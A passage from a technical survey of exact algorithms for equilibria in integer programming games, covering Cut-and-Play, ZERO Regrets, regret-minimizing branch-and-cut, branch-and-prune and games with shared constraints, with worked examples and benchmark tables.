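The upper limits on x₁ and x₂ also have multipliers, but these are zero here. B's conditions are the same, except that item i has value 2 − xᵢ and the multiplier is ν. Solving both players' conditions together gives the relaxed equilibrium found earlier, x = y = (¾, ¾), with μ = 0.875 and ν = 0.625.

When each interaction term multiplies one of the player's variables by one of a rival's, as here, every quantity in these conditions is linear. Specialized solvers for such problems are fast. Writing each either-or condition with a binary variable and using an integer programming solver is slower, but it lets the algorithm choose the relaxed equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

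### Value cuts

The quickest way to test a player's point is to compare its payoff with the best payoff the player can get from a feasible strategy. At the relaxed equilibrium, B holds ¾ of each item, so A's payoff is 1.75x₁ + 1.75x₂. A's point (¾, ¾) gives 2.625, but A's best feasible strategy gives only 1.75.

A linear function has the same maximum over the hull as over the feasible strategies, so A's point must lie outside the hull. Every point in the hull must satisfy

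1.75x₁ + 1.75x₂ ≤ 1.75, or x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

This inequality is a value cut. B's payoff is 1.25y₁ + 1.25y₂ and the best feasible value is 1.25, so the value cut for B is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. As shown earlier, these two inequalities reduce the relaxed sets to the exact hulls, where each player's equilibrium strategy is (½, ½).

In larger games, a single value cut rarely describes a whole hull, but the algorithm needs only enough cuts for one equilibrium to lie inside the hulls.

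### The separation oracle

A point can pass the payoff test and still lie outside the hull. For example, if both items were worth nothing to A, every point, including the infeasible (¾, ¾), would give A a payoff of zero. Cut-and-Play therefore needs a general test, called a separation oracle, which either writes the point as a weighted average of feasible strategies or returns an inequality that separates it from the hull.

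The oracle keeps a list of feasible strategies and repeats three steps:

1. Solve a linear program to check whether the point is a weighted average of the listed strategies. If it is, return the weights.
2. Otherwise, the linear program gives a linear function that is larger at the point than at any listed strategy. Solve an integer program to maximize this function over all the player's feasible strategies.
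3. If the maximum is below the function's value at the point, return the inequality that the function is at most this maximum. If not, add the maximizing strategy to the list and go back to step 1.

Suppose the oracle tests A's point (½, ½) and has only (1, 0) on its list. The function x₂ − x₁ is 0 at the point and −1 at (1, 0). Its maximum over the feasible strategies is 1, at (0, 1), so the oracle adds that strategy. The point is now the average of the two listed strategies, so A plays each with probability ½ in equilibrium.

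Suppose A's items are worthless, the point is (¾, ¾), and the list contains only (0, 0). The function x₁ + x₂ is 1.5 at the point but at most 1 at any feasible strategy, so the oracle returns x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

If the hull is a polyhedron, it has finitely many vertices, and the oracle never adds the same vertex twice, so each test ends. The test approximates the hull from the inside, like the sampled generation method, but it samples one player's strategies at a time and never solves a sampled game.

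### Branching and unbounded games

If the sets are bounded, the relaxed game always has a pure equilibrium, and Cut-and-Play needs only cuts. If they are unbounded, the relaxed game may have no equilibrium even if the original game has one. The algorithm then has no point to cut off, so it shrinks the sets by branching on an either-or condition or by adding another valid inequality.

Branching on x₁ in the two-item example splits A's relaxed set into a part with x₁ = 0, where x₂ ranges from 0 to 1, and a part with x₁ = 1, where x₂ is at most ½. Cut-and-Play takes the convex hull of their union, because a mixed strategy can combine strategies from both parts. An ordinary integer programming solver would treat the parts as separate problems.

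The new set satisfies x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁/2, which excludes (¾, ¾). But it still contains (½, ¾), which is outside the hull of A's feasible strategies. Branching on one variable may therefore leave an infeasible point in the set, so the algorithm also needs the oracle's cuts.

If the algorithm reaches the exact hulls and the game over them has no pure equilibrium, the original game has no mixed equilibrium. *The Cut-and-Play Algorithm* proves that the method always ends with an equilibrium or a proof that none exists, provided that the hulls are polyhedra and that the cuts and branches can construct them in finitely many steps.

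### The two methods compared

*The Cut-and-Play Algorithm* compares the methods on the same 70 knapsack games, with a limit of 300 seconds per game. The 30 smaller games have two players with 20 items or three players with 10 or 20. The 40 larger games have two players with 40 to 100 items or three players with 40. In the table, the faster version of Cut-and-Play accepts any relaxed equilibrium, and the selective version looks for the one with the highest total payoff. Both add standard integer programming cuts. The payoff columns show the average improvement in total payoff over the equilibria from the sampled generation method.

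| Method | Time, smaller games | Payoff, smaller games | Time, larger games | Payoff, larger games | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled generation | 0.73 s | – | 20.86 s | – | 6 |
| Cut-and-Play, faster | 0.04 s | +4.9% | 4.32 s | +15.9% | 0 |
| Cut-and-Play, selective | 6.31 s | +13.3% | 68.20 s | +22.3% | 0 |

The times are shifted geometric means, averages that give less weight to a few very slow games. The faster version of Cut-and-Play was quicker and more reliable than the sampled generation method and achieved a higher total payoff. On the larger games, it needed about eight rounds and 14 cuts. Without the standard integer programming cuts, it needed nearly 14 rounds and took 6.68 seconds.

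The selective version found equilibria with higher total payoffs but was slower than the sampled generation method. It is not guaranteed to find the best equilibrium, because it selects from the equilibria of the relaxed game and stops at the first one selected that passes the hull test.

The paper attributes the higher payoffs to the larger sets that Cut-and-Play searches. The comparison cannot separate this effect from the effect of the starting point, because the sampled generation method usually starts from the strategies each player would choose with no rivals. The comparison also omits the shortcut through correlated equilibria, which avoids the support search and solved the hardest two-player games in seconds.

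Cut-and-Play also handles games outside integer programming. *The Cut-and-Play Algorithm* tests it on games in which each player is the leader of a leader–follower game, using two branching rules. In 50 hard instances with seven leaders and seven followers each, Cut-and-Play found an equilibrium in 41 with one rule and 35 with the other. A specialized algorithm solved none, because of time limits and numerical errors. The specialized algorithm solved all 50 easier instances and was slightly faster on them than Cut-and-Play, which solved 47.

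### Which method suits which game

| Method | Strategy sets | Payoffs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled generation | Bounded, integer or mixed-integer | Separable and Lipschitz | One equilibrium, or an ε-equilibrium if some variables are continuous |
| Exhaustive version | Bounded, all variables integer | Any that the solver can handle | All equilibria |
| Cut-and-Play | Hulls with flat sides, bounded or unbounded | Linear in the player's own variables | One equilibrium, or a proof that none exists |

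For knapsack games and others with linear payoffs, Cut-and-Play is the better choice on the published evidence, especially when equilibria mix many strategies and the support search becomes slow. It is also the only one of the three methods that can prove an unbounded game has no equilibrium. The sampled generation method can run forever on such a game. In Wald's game, for example, where the player who names the larger number wins, it would keep adding larger numbers.

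The sampled generation method suits games with nonlinear payoffs and continuous variables, such as lot-sizing, where a firm's revenue contains the square of its own sales. In Cut-and-Play, these squares lead to hulls with curved sides, which the method cannot handle. Sampling avoids this because it needs only a solver for each player's best-response problem. It works best when a few strategies per player are enough, as in the kidney exchange tests.

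The exhaustive version is worth its longer running time when the game is small enough and the conclusion depends on which equilibrium occurs. For example, a regulator who sees only one equilibrium of a lot-sizing game cannot tell whether the game has one equilibrium or 70.

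## Computing pure equilibria when strategy sets are independent

A game with bounded strategy sets may have no pure equilibrium, so an exact algorithm must either find one or prove that none exists. Best-response dynamics can find an equilibrium but cannot prove that none exists. The exact methods in this section borrow from integer programming and apply to games in which no player's choice affects what another player may choose. They add inequalities that every pure equilibrium satisfies, minimize the players' total regret, or discard regions where some player would always want to change strategy.

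### Equilibrium inequalities

The definition of a pure equilibrium contains one condition for each feasible strategy x̂ᵖ that a player p could switch to:

Πᵖ(x̂ᵖ, x⁻ᵖ) ≤ Πᵖ(xᵖ, x⁻ᵖ).

Dragotto and Scatamacchia call this an equilibrium inequality. The deviation x̂ᵖ is fixed, and the variables are all the players' strategies. In the two-item example, A can always take item 1 and earn 1 + y₁, so every pure equilibrium satisfies

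1 + y₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₁y₁ + x₂y₂.

The products xᵢyᵢ make this nonlinear. One can replace each product with a new binary variable zᵢ and add the constraints zᵢ ≤ xᵢ, zᵢ ≤ yᵢ and zᵢ ≥ xᵢ + yᵢ − 1, which force zᵢ to equal xᵢyᵢ whenever xᵢ and yᵢ are binary. Many other nonlinear payoffs can be made linear in a similar way, but this adds variables.

Equilibrium inequalities, unlike the cuts in Cut-and-Play, also remove feasible profiles, because they involve several players' variables at once and require that no player has a better reply.

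A profile of feasible strategies is a pure equilibrium exactly when it satisfies all the equilibrium inequalities. The inequalities for strategies that are a best response to some combination of the other players' strategies are enough, since a player who can gain by deviating can gain by switching to a best response. There may still be exponentially many of these inequalities, so an algorithm has to generate them as it runs.

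### The ZERO Regrets algorithm

ZERO Regrets, by Dragotto and Scatamacchia, finds the pure equilibrium that maximizes a chosen objective, such as the players' total payoff. All variables must be bounded integers.

1. Maximize the objective over all feasible profiles that satisfy the inequalities found so far. At the start there are none.
2. If no profile is left, stop. The game has no pure equilibrium.
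3. Compute each player's best response to the profile from step 1. If nobody can gain, stop and return the profile.
4. For each player who can gain, add the equilibrium inequality for that player's best response, and return to step 1.

Dragotto and Scatamacchia compare this to a planner who proposes the best plan for everyone, hears the players' objections and revises the plan.

The algorithm never excludes a pure equilibrium, because every pure equilibrium satisfies every equilibrium inequality. If step 2 finds no profile left, the game therefore has no pure equilibrium. If step 3 returns a profile, no player can gain by deviating from it, so it is an equilibrium. Its objective value is the highest in a set that contains all the pure equilibria, so no equilibrium has a higher one.

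Each unsuccessful round adds an inequality that the current profile violates, so the inequality must be new. There is at most one inequality for each strategy of each player, so the algorithm must stop. For two players with 1,000 strategies each, there are at most 2,000 inequalities, although the game has a million profiles.

### Two small runs

In the two-item example, the interaction terms cancel in the total payoff, which is x₁ + x₂ + 2y₁ + 2y₂. This equals 3 whenever each player takes an item, so several profiles are optimal in step 1. The table shows one possible run.

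| Round | Profile from step 1 | Profitable deviation | Inequality added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both take item 1 | B to item 2 | 2 − x₂ ≤ 2y₁ + 2y₂ − z₁ − z₂ |
| 2 | A takes item 1, B takes item 2 | A to item 2 | 1 + y₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + z₁ + z₂ |
| 3 | Both take item 2 | B to item 1 | 2 − x₁ ≤ 2y₁ + 2y₂ − z₁ − z₂ |
| 4 | A takes item 2, B takes item 1 | A to item 1 | 1 + y₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + z₁ + z₂ |
| 5 | None left | – | – |

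The first inequality also excludes every profile in which B takes nothing, and the second excludes every profile in which A takes nothing. This leaves none of the nine profiles, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

The fractional point where every xᵢ and yᵢ is ½ and each zᵢ is ¼ satisfies all four inequalities. These values are the averages of the variables in the game's mixed equilibrium. Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, and its averages satisfy all the equilibrium inequalities because no player can gain in expectation from a fixed deviation. Linear programming with these inequalities alone can therefore never prove that a game has no pure equilibrium. The solver also has to use the integer requirement, usually by branching.

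Dragotto and Scatamacchia give an example that does have a pure equilibrium. Each player has a budget of 4, item 1 weighs 3 and item 2 weighs 2, and the payoffs are

Player 1: 6x₁ + x₂ − 4x₁y₁ + 6x₂y₂

Player 2: 4y₁ + 2y₂ − x₁y₁ − x₂y₂.

The highest total payoff is 8. In one profile with this total, player 1 takes item 1 and player 2 takes item 2. Player 2 earns 2 but could earn 3 by switching to item 1, and the resulting inequality lowers the highest total to 5. If both players take item 1, they earn 2 and 3, which adds up to 5, and this profile is an equilibrium. The total is also 5 when player 1 takes item 2 and player 2 takes item 1. If the solver returned that profile first, the algorithm would need one more inequality, because player 1 could earn 2 instead of 1 by switching to item 1.

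One can list all pure equilibria by recording each equilibrium found, adding a constraint that excludes only that profile, and continuing until no profile is left. With binary variables, the constraint requires at least one variable to differ from its value in the recorded profile. The equilibria appear in order from best to worst.

### Extra inequalities for knapsack games

Dragotto and Scatamacchia speed up the search in knapsack games with two more kinds of inequality. The first compares two items. Suppose item 1 weighs no more than item 2 and is worth 5 to 8 to a player, depending on the rivals' choices, while item 2 is worth 2 to 4. A player who took item 2 but not item 1 could always gain by swapping them, so every equilibrium satisfies x₂ ≤ x₁.

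The second kind applies when an item has negative value to a player whenever a certain rival takes it, so the two cannot both take it in equilibrium. Dragotto and Scatamacchia extend this to groups of rivals whose combined effect makes the item's value negative, but the rule as they state it can exclude equilibria in games with three or more players. Suppose an item is worth 1 to player 1, but 2 less if player 2 takes it and 3 more if player 3 does. Players 2 and 3 each value the item at 1 whatever the others do. If everyone has room for it, the only equilibrium is for all three to take it, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2. The rule excludes this equilibrium because it includes only player 2's effect, and so does not allow players 1 and 2 to both take the item.

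The rule is valid in games with two players or no positive interactions. In other games, one can correct it by lifting the restriction whenever a rival who is outside the group and has a positive effect takes the item.

### Tests of ZERO Regrets

The main tests used 72 knapsack games with two or three players and 25 to 100 items. The interaction terms were all equal and positive, positive but varied, or a mix of positive and negative. The algorithm looked for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff and had 30 minutes per game. Each cell of the table covers three games with different budgets. The average times count unsolved games as 30 minutes. If the algorithm solved fewer than three games, the number solved is in brackets.

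| Players | Items | Equal, positive | Varied, positive | Mixed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 6.3 s |
| 2 | 75 | 0.6 s | 8.4 s | 48 s |
| 2 | 100 | 0.8 s | 220 s | 1,205 s (1) |
| 3 | 50 | 18 s | 626 s (2) | 382 s |
| 3 | 75 | 4.7 s | 983 s (2) | 659 s (2) |
| 3 | 100 | 1,201 s (1) | 1,800 s (0) | 1,200 s (1) |

ZERO Regrets solved all the 25-item games. Including those, it solved 34 of the 36 two-player games and 26 of the 36 three-player games. It needed few equilibrium inequalities. The two-player games with 100 items and varied positive interactions required about 205 inequalities on average.

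Finding an equilibrium was often much faster than proving which one was best. In the two-player games with 100 items and mixed signs, finding the first equilibrium took 11 seconds on average, but two of the three games reached the time limit.

ZERO Regrets found no equilibrium in any of the nine three-player games with mixed signs and at least 50 items. It reported a proof of nonexistence for six and ran out of time on the other three. These are the games in which the group rule can exclude equilibria. If the tests used the rule as stated, some of the six may have an equilibrium after all.

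Dragotto and Scatamacchia also tested three other kinds of game:

- **Network formation.** Three players each buy a path through a network and share the cost of any link they use together. Networks had 50 to 500 nodes. ZERO Regrets solved 27 of 30 games within 30 minutes each, and averaged 87 seconds on the largest network, which had 1,060 links.
- **Facility location.** Two or three sellers choose where to open shops among 50 sites and how to design them. ZERO Regrets solved 62 of 64 games within an hour each.
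- **Quadratic games.** Players choose bounded integers and have quadratic costs. ZERO Regrets listed every pure equilibrium, or proved that there was none, in all 56 games of a standard set. The whole set took 416 seconds.

The facility location games came from Crönert and Minner. Their exhaustive sampling method took 163,315 seconds on one game that ZERO Regrets solved in 1,636, but their method also searched for mixed equilibria, which is harder.

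### Total regret

ZERO Regrets starts from an objective for the whole group and checks the players' incentives afterwards. One can instead make those incentives the objective. Let x be the current profile and let y contain one possible deviation for each player. In terms of payoffs, the Nikaido–Isoda function is

Ψ(x, y) = Σₚ [Πᵖ(yᵖ, x⁻ᵖ) − Πᵖ(xᵖ, x⁻ᵖ)].

The function adds up what each player would gain by deviating alone. This sum is largest when every yᵖ is a best response to x⁻ᵖ, and its maximum is the players' total regret V(x). V(x) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when x is a pure equilibrium.

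In the two-item example, total regret is 1 in each of the four profiles where both players take an item, because one player cannot improve and the other could gain 1. In the other five profiles, it is 2 or 3. The minimum total regret is therefore 1, which proves again that the game has no pure equilibrium.

Minimizing V is a bilevel problem, with the same nested structure as a leader–follower game. The outer problem is to choose a profile that minimizes total regret, and the inner problem is to find the deviations that maximize it. In a paper dated November 2026, Duguet and colleagues solve this with a branch-and-cut algorithm, which also handles some games with shared constraints by using a different kind of cut.

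### Branch-and-cut

The difficulty in computing V is that each player's best-response payoff changes with the rivals' choices. Duguet and colleagues replace it with a variable ηᵖ, an estimate that may start too low, and minimize

Σₚ [ηᵖ − Πᵖ(x)].

At first, the only constraint on ηᵖ is a constant lower bound. The algorithm also drops the integer requirement, as a solver for integer programs would, and builds a search tree. Each node of the tree is the relaxed problem plus some restrictions on the variables. In terms of payoffs, the algorithm treats a node as follows:

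1. Solve the node's problem. If it has no solution or its minimum is above zero, discard the node.
2. If an integer variable has a fractional value, split the node in two. For example, if the value is 2.4, one new node requires the variable to be at most 2 and the other requires it to be at least 3.
3. Otherwise, compute every player's best response. If total regret is zero, return the profile and stop.
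4. If not, choose a player p whose estimate is below their best-response payoff, add the cut ηᵖ ≥ Πᵖ(x̂ᵖ, x⁻ᵖ), where x̂ᵖ is the best response just found, and return to step 1.

Step 4 can always find such a player because the node's minimum is at most zero but the true total regret is positive, so at least one estimate must be too low. The cut raises that estimate. It is valid for every profile because a player's best-response payoff is never below the payoff from x̂ᵖ.

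This process never discards an equilibrium. If x is an equilibrium, setting each ηᵖ equal to Πᵖ(x) satisfies all the cuts and makes the objective zero. A node with a minimum above zero therefore contains no equilibrium, and if the algorithm discards every node, the game has none.

In the two-item example, suppose both estimates start at zero and the algorithm reaches a node where both players take item 1. The objective is 0 − 3 = −3. Item 1 is a best response for A, and item 2 is one for B, which gives the cuts

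η_A ≥ 1 + y₁ and η_B ≥ 2 − x₂.

At this profile both estimates must now be at least 2, so the objective rises to 4 − 3 = 1 and the algorithm can discard the node.

The cuts for the other two deviations are η_A ≥ 1 + y₂ and η_B ≥ 2 − x₁. With all four cuts, the minimum over the relaxed strategy sets is still −1.5, reached when both players choose (¾, ¾). The minimum can be negative because fractional strategies can have higher payoffs than any integer best response. Here their payoffs total 4.5, while those of the best integer responses total 3. The algorithm has to branch until the remaining fractional strategies no longer make the minimum negative.

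ZERO Regrets solves a new integer program in every round, whereas branch-and-cut adds cuts within a single tree. Branch-and-cut also allows continuous variables.

### When branch-and-cut must stop

With continuous variables, the algorithm could add cuts forever. Duguet and colleagues prove that it stops if there are finitely many best-response sets, where a best-response set contains all the players' best responses to some profile.

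Suppose the algorithm adds a cut for player p at one profile and later, in the same node, reaches another profile with the same best-response set. The strategy in the old cut is also a best response to the new profile, so the cut already forces ηᵖ up to player p's best-response payoff, and the algorithm needs no further cut for player p there. With n players, each best-response set can therefore lead to at most n cuts in a node. Because the strategy sets are bounded, the tree has finitely many nodes.

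The condition holds in two important cases:

- The constraints are linear and each payoff is linear, or more generally convex, in the player's own continuous variables. With the integer variables fixed, the best choices then form one or more faces of a polytope, such as corners or edges, and a polytope has only finitely many faces.
- Each payoff depends only on the player's own strategy and the rivals' integer variables. This includes every game in which all variables are integers.

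A knapsack game in which some items are divisible falls under the first case. The game between two firms with a price of 10 minus total output and a fixed cost of 5 falls under neither case, because it has infinitely many best-response sets: an open firm's best output is (10 − x′)/2, which changes whenever the rival's output x′ does. Branch-and-cut may still solve such a game, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

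The first case also includes the mixed strategies of a finite game, since a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities. Branch-and-cut could therefore search for mixed equilibria, but it would need one variable for every pure strategy. Duguet and colleagues do not claim that it has an advantage over methods designed to find mixed equilibria.

### Tests of branch-and-cut

Duguet and colleagues generated 1,350 knapsack games with two to four players and 5 to 80 items, and gave the algorithm an hour for each. It solved 42% of them. The table shows how many of the 45 games it solved at each of several sizes, and the percentage it solved over all ten sizes tested.

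| Players | 10 items | 20 items | 40 items | 80 items | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 44 | 26 | 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 45 | 32 | 5 | 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 45 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 28% |

When half the items in each game were divisible, the percentages were similar: 55%, 40% and 32%. The search trees were much smaller, with fewer than 1,400 nodes, and some unsolved games had only three nodes. Much of the time must therefore be spent on individual nodes. A node's objective contains products of different players' variables, so even the relaxed problem is nonconvex and can be hard to solve.

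To measure how much using the game structure helps, Duguet and colleagues compared their algorithm with two alternatives on the integer games. MibS, a general solver for bilevel problems, solved 11% of the games when applied to a linear version of the total-regret problem. Their own algorithm solved 13% when they replaced its best-response cuts with simpler ones that each exclude just one profile. On the 124 games that all three methods solved, the average time was 186 seconds for MibS, 154 seconds with the simpler cuts and 1 second with the best-response cuts. Best-response cuts work much better because each one raises a player's estimate at many profiles at once.

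ZERO Regrets is clearly stronger than branch-and-cut on purely integer knapsack games. On the two-player games that Dragotto and Scatamacchia used, branch-and-cut solved every game with 25 items but only one of the nine with 75. ZERO Regrets solved all nine, even though it had to find the best equilibrium, while branch-and-cut can stop at the first. Duguet and colleagues had expected this, because their branch-and-cut method is more general and lacks the extra inequalities for knapsack games.

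### Branching without a bound

An ordinary integer programming solver discards a region when the region's best possible objective value is worse than that of a solution already found. In a game, each player has a different objective, so there is no obvious value to compare. Sagratella proposed a branching method that uses the players' incentives to discard regions. It finds all pure equilibria of games in which the variables are bounded integers and each player's cost is convex in their own variables.

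The method solves the relaxed game in a region. If the equilibrium is fractional, the method splits the region on a fractional variable. If the equilibrium is an integer point, the method checks whether that point is an equilibrium of the full game, then splits the rest of the region into boxes around the point.

It would be a mistake to discard the whole region when an integer point fails this check. In an example by Sagratella, two players choose integers x and y from −1 to 2 and minimize these costs:

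Player 1: (7/16)x² − xy + ½x

Player 2: ½y² − ¾xy

In the region where neither number is negative, the only relaxed equilibrium is (0,0). It is not an equilibrium of the full game, because player 1 would rather choose −1. Yet the region contains two equilibria of the full game, (1,1) and (2,2).

Sagratella's rule uses marginal costs to discard profiles. If a player's cost rises with one of their variables throughout a region, no equilibrium in the region can have that variable above its lower limit, because the player could gain by lowering it. If the cost falls throughout the region instead, the variable must be at its upper limit in any equilibrium there.

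The game with four equilibria from the earlier section shows how much work this rule can save. Player 1's marginal cost is 9x + 7y − 72, player 2's is 9y + 7x − 72, and both variables run from 0 to 9. The relaxed equilibrium is (4.5, 4.5), so branching on both variables gives four regions of 25 profiles each. Where both variables are at least 5, both marginal costs are at least 8, so only (5,5) could be an equilibrium, but player 1's best response to 5 is 4. Where both are at most 4, both marginal costs are at most −8, so only (4,4) could be an equilibrium, and it isn't one either. These two checks rule out half the profiles, and the four equilibria are in the other two regions.

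The method tests the marginal cost only where it is smallest, which avoids checking every point. In the region where both variables are at least 5, both marginal costs are smallest at (5,5), because raising either variable increases them both.

When costs are quadratic and the only constraints are bounds, Sagratella also tightens the bounds before branching. In the earlier game where two firms choose whole-number outputs from 0 to 10, neither wants to produce more than 5, even if its rival produces nothing, so the number of profiles to search falls from 121 to 36.

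### Branch-and-prune

*A branch-and-prune algorithm for discrete Nash equilibrium problems* (Schwarze and Stein, 2022) extends the rule to strategy sets with general convex constraints. If a player's cost rises with a variable throughout a region, lowering that variable by 1 from any equilibrium in the region must violate a constraint. The extended rule requires the cost to be strictly convex in that variable, but not in all the player's variables together, so it covers some nonconvex costs.

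Duguet and colleagues ran branch-and-prune and branch-and-cut on the 56 quadratic games mentioned above, with an hour for each game. Each game has two or three players, and each player has two to five variables. Branch-and-prune found an equilibrium in 21 games. Branch-and-cut solved 52, finding an equilibrium in 33 and proving that the other 19 have none. Where both found an equilibrium, branch-and-cut was 6.8 times as fast on average. Branch-and-prune is designed to find every equilibrium, but the comparison counted only its time to the first.

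ZERO Regrets had already listed every equilibrium in all 56 games in about seven minutes. It used eight processor threads, while branch-and-cut used a single core, but this difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap in speed, since branch-and-cut left four games unsolved after an hour each.

Kirst, Schwarze and Stein (2022), in *A branch-and-bound algorithm for non-convex Nash equilibrium problems*, give a related method for games whose variables are continuous and have only upper and lower bounds. The method splits the ranges of the players' variables into smaller and smaller boxes and discards boxes that cannot contain an equilibrium. The result approximates the set of all ε-equilibria for a chosen ε. Duguet and colleagues list this work among methods for integer programming games, although it does not handle integer variables.

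### Choosing an exact method

| Method | Variables | Payoffs or costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO Regrets | Bounded integers | Payoffs that a solver can make linear | The best equilibrium, or all of them |
| Branch-and-cut | Bounded, integer or mixed | Finitely many best-response sets, to guarantee that it stops | One equilibrium |
| Sagratella's branching method | Bounded integers | Costs convex in the player's own variables | All equilibria |
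| Branch-and-prune | Bounded integers | Costs strictly convex in single variables | All equilibria |
| Method of Kirst and colleagues | Bounded, continuous | Costs may be nonconvex | An approximation of all ε-equilibria |

The first four methods can also prove that a game has no pure equilibrium. In their 2023 tutorial, Carvalho and colleagues reviewed six algorithms, including all of these except branch-and-cut and the method for continuous games, and saw no dominant one. For purely integer games, ZERO Regrets now has the strongest published test results. It solved more games, and it also returns the best equilibrium. Hao and colleagues extend it to games where players share constraints by adding conditions that keep the inequalities valid.

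Branch-and-cut is the natural choice when some variables are continuous. Dragotto and Scatamacchia suggest that ZERO Regrets could handle such games up to a numerical tolerance, but their proof that it stops does not cover these games, because a player may have infinitely many deviations.

For large games, it makes sense to try the random-restart search first, since ZERO Regrets already has difficulty with three players and 100 items. An equilibrium found by the random-restart search can also reduce what an exact method has to consider. If the equilibrium has a total payoff of 500, for example, ZERO Regrets can ignore every profile with a lower total while it looks for the best equilibrium.

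## Games in which players share constraints

When players share constraints, one player's choice can change another's options as well as their payoff. In the games covered so far, it could change only the payoff. For example, if two firms rent space in the same warehouse, neither can use the space that the other has taken. Harks and Schwarz also mention joint road and production capacities, and markets where a seller's price determines which bundles of goods fit a buyer's budget. Players in this section minimize costs unless an example gives payoffs.

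### Deviations that are only sometimes feasible

Let X be the set of jointly feasible profiles, which satisfy every player's own constraints and all the shared ones. When the rivals play x⁻ᵖ, player p can choose any strategy in

Xᵖ(x⁻ᵖ) = { xᵖ : (xᵖ, x⁻ᵖ) ∈ X }.

A pure equilibrium of a generalized integer programming game is a jointly feasible profile in which no player can lower their cost by switching to another strategy that is feasible given the other players' strategies. If no player's feasible set depends on the others' strategies, the game is an ordinary integer programming game. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is therefore at least as hard for generalized games as for ordinary ones.

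Shared constraints can create equilibria. In the two-item example, suppose there is only one unit of each item, so x₁ + y₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ + y₂ ≤ 1. A still wants the item that B holds but can no longer take it. The game now has two pure equilibria, in which A and B hold different items. The old mixed equilibrium is no longer feasible, because players who randomize independently would choose the same item half the time.

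Potential functions still work: a profile with the highest potential among the jointly feasible ones is a pure equilibrium.

However, equilibrium inequalities can fail. In an example from Hao and colleagues, two players choose integers x₁ from 0 to 5 and x₂ from 1 to 4, subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6. Player 1's cost is (6 − x₁)x₂, which falls as x₁ rises. To complete the game, let player 2's cost be 4 − x₂. Each player then does best by choosing the largest integer the constraints allow, so the pure equilibria are (5,1), (4,2), (3,3) and (2,4).

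The ordinary equilibrium inequality for player 1's deviation to 4 is

(6 − x₁)x₂ ≤ 2x₂, or x₁ ≥ 4.

This wrongly excludes (3,3) and (2,4), where player 1 cannot choose 4 because player 2 has taken too much. The inequality for player 1's deviation to 5 requires x₁ = 5, and the one for player 2's deviation to 4 requires x₂ = 4. Together these exceed the shared limit, so an algorithm that used both inequalities would find no equilibrium, although the game has four.

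### Convexification with shared constraints

The test by Harks and Schwarz described earlier replaces each player's strategy set with its convex hull and each cost with its convex envelope. With shared constraints, a player's hull depends on the rivals' strategies x⁻ᵖ. In the example, player 1 can choose 0, 1, 2 or 3 when x₂ = 3, so the hull is the interval from 0 to 3. The hull matters only for rivals' strategies that occur in some jointly feasible profile. For other strategies, such as x₂ = 2.5, one can choose whatever set gives the simplest formula.

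The method is most useful for games that Harks and Schwarz call quasi-linear. In these games, once the rivals' strategies are fixed, each player of the convexified game minimizes a linear objective subject to linear constraints. A best response therefore solves a linear program, and linear programming duality gives its optimal value in terms of dual variables on the constraints.

In the example, player 1 wants to maximize x₁x₂ for a given x₂, subject to x₁ ≤ 5 and x₁ ≤ 6 − x₂. Let μ₁ and ν₁ be nonnegative prices on these two limits, with μ₁ + ν₁ ≥ x₂. For any such prices, 5μ₁ + (6 − x₂)ν₁ is at least as large as the best value player 1 can reach, and the cheapest prices make the two equal. Player 1's regret is therefore the smallest possible value of

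5μ₁ + (6 − x₂)ν₁ − x₁x₂.

Similarly, player 2's regret is the smallest value of 4μ₂ + (6 − x₁)ν₂ − x₂ with μ₂ + ν₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two expressions and minimizing the total over the prices and the jointly feasible profiles gives a single optimization problem, with no inner problem for the best responses. A profile is a pure equilibrium exactly when the total is zero for some choice of prices. At (3,3), the total is zero when ν₁ = 3, ν₂ = 1 and the other prices are zero. At (3,2), the smallest total is 3, because player 1 could save 2 and player 2 could save 1.

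The problem is hard to solve because it multiplies prices by strategies, as in (6 − x₂)ν₁, which makes it nonconvex. Harks and Schwarz solved it with the general-purpose solver BARON for games in which players send whole units of flow through a network with shared capacities. On average, this found integer equilibria faster than applying existing methods for convex games and then rounding the results.

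The method also needs linear inequalities that describe every relevant hull. In the flow games, the original constraints already describe the hulls. For other games, Duguet and colleagues object that finding these inequalities takes a lot of computation.

Convexification can destroy the shared form of the constraints. Suppose the only jointly feasible profiles are (1,2), (3,2) and (2,1). When player 2 chooses 2, player 1 can choose 1 or 3, and the convex hull of these choices also contains 2. But when player 1 chooses 2, player 2 can choose only 1. Convexification therefore allows (2,2) for player 1 but not for player 2, which a shared constraint cannot do. Allowing (2,2) for both players could eliminate an equilibrium. If player 2 prefers higher numbers, (2,1) is an equilibrium of the original game but not of the enlarged one, because player 2 would switch to 2.

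When all variables are binary and the constraints are shared, the convexified game has a convex shared constraint set. This is because a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 is never an average of other such points. If the rivals' binary strategies are fixed in the convex hull of all jointly feasible profiles, what remains is therefore exactly the convex hull of the player's own options. Harks and Schwarz prove the same result for their flow games. Methods for convex games with shared constraints, which researchers have studied since the 1960s, then apply to the convexified game.

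### Intersection cuts

The branch-and-cut algorithm of Duguet and colleagues avoids computing hulls. As in the previous section, it minimizes total regret using an estimate ηᵖ for each player, here of the lowest cost player p can reach. This estimate may start too high. A best-response cut would lower it to the cost of a particular deviation, but that is wrong wherever the other players' choices make the deviation infeasible.

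For games with shared constraints, the algorithm instead uses intersection cuts, which Balas introduced for integer programming in 1971. In an example by Duguet and colleagues, three players must each take one of two items, and only two units of item 1 are available. Player 1 pays 0 for item 1 and 1 for item 2, while players 2 and 3 prefer item 2. All three estimates start at 2. In the first solution, everyone takes item 2, but player 1 would rather take item 1.

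Let s be the number of rivals who take item 1, so the current solution has s = 0 and η₁ = 2. The algorithm constructs a cut in four steps:

1. Find a cone with its tip at the current solution that contains every equilibrium still in the node. Here, s can only rise from 0 and η₁ can only fall from 2.
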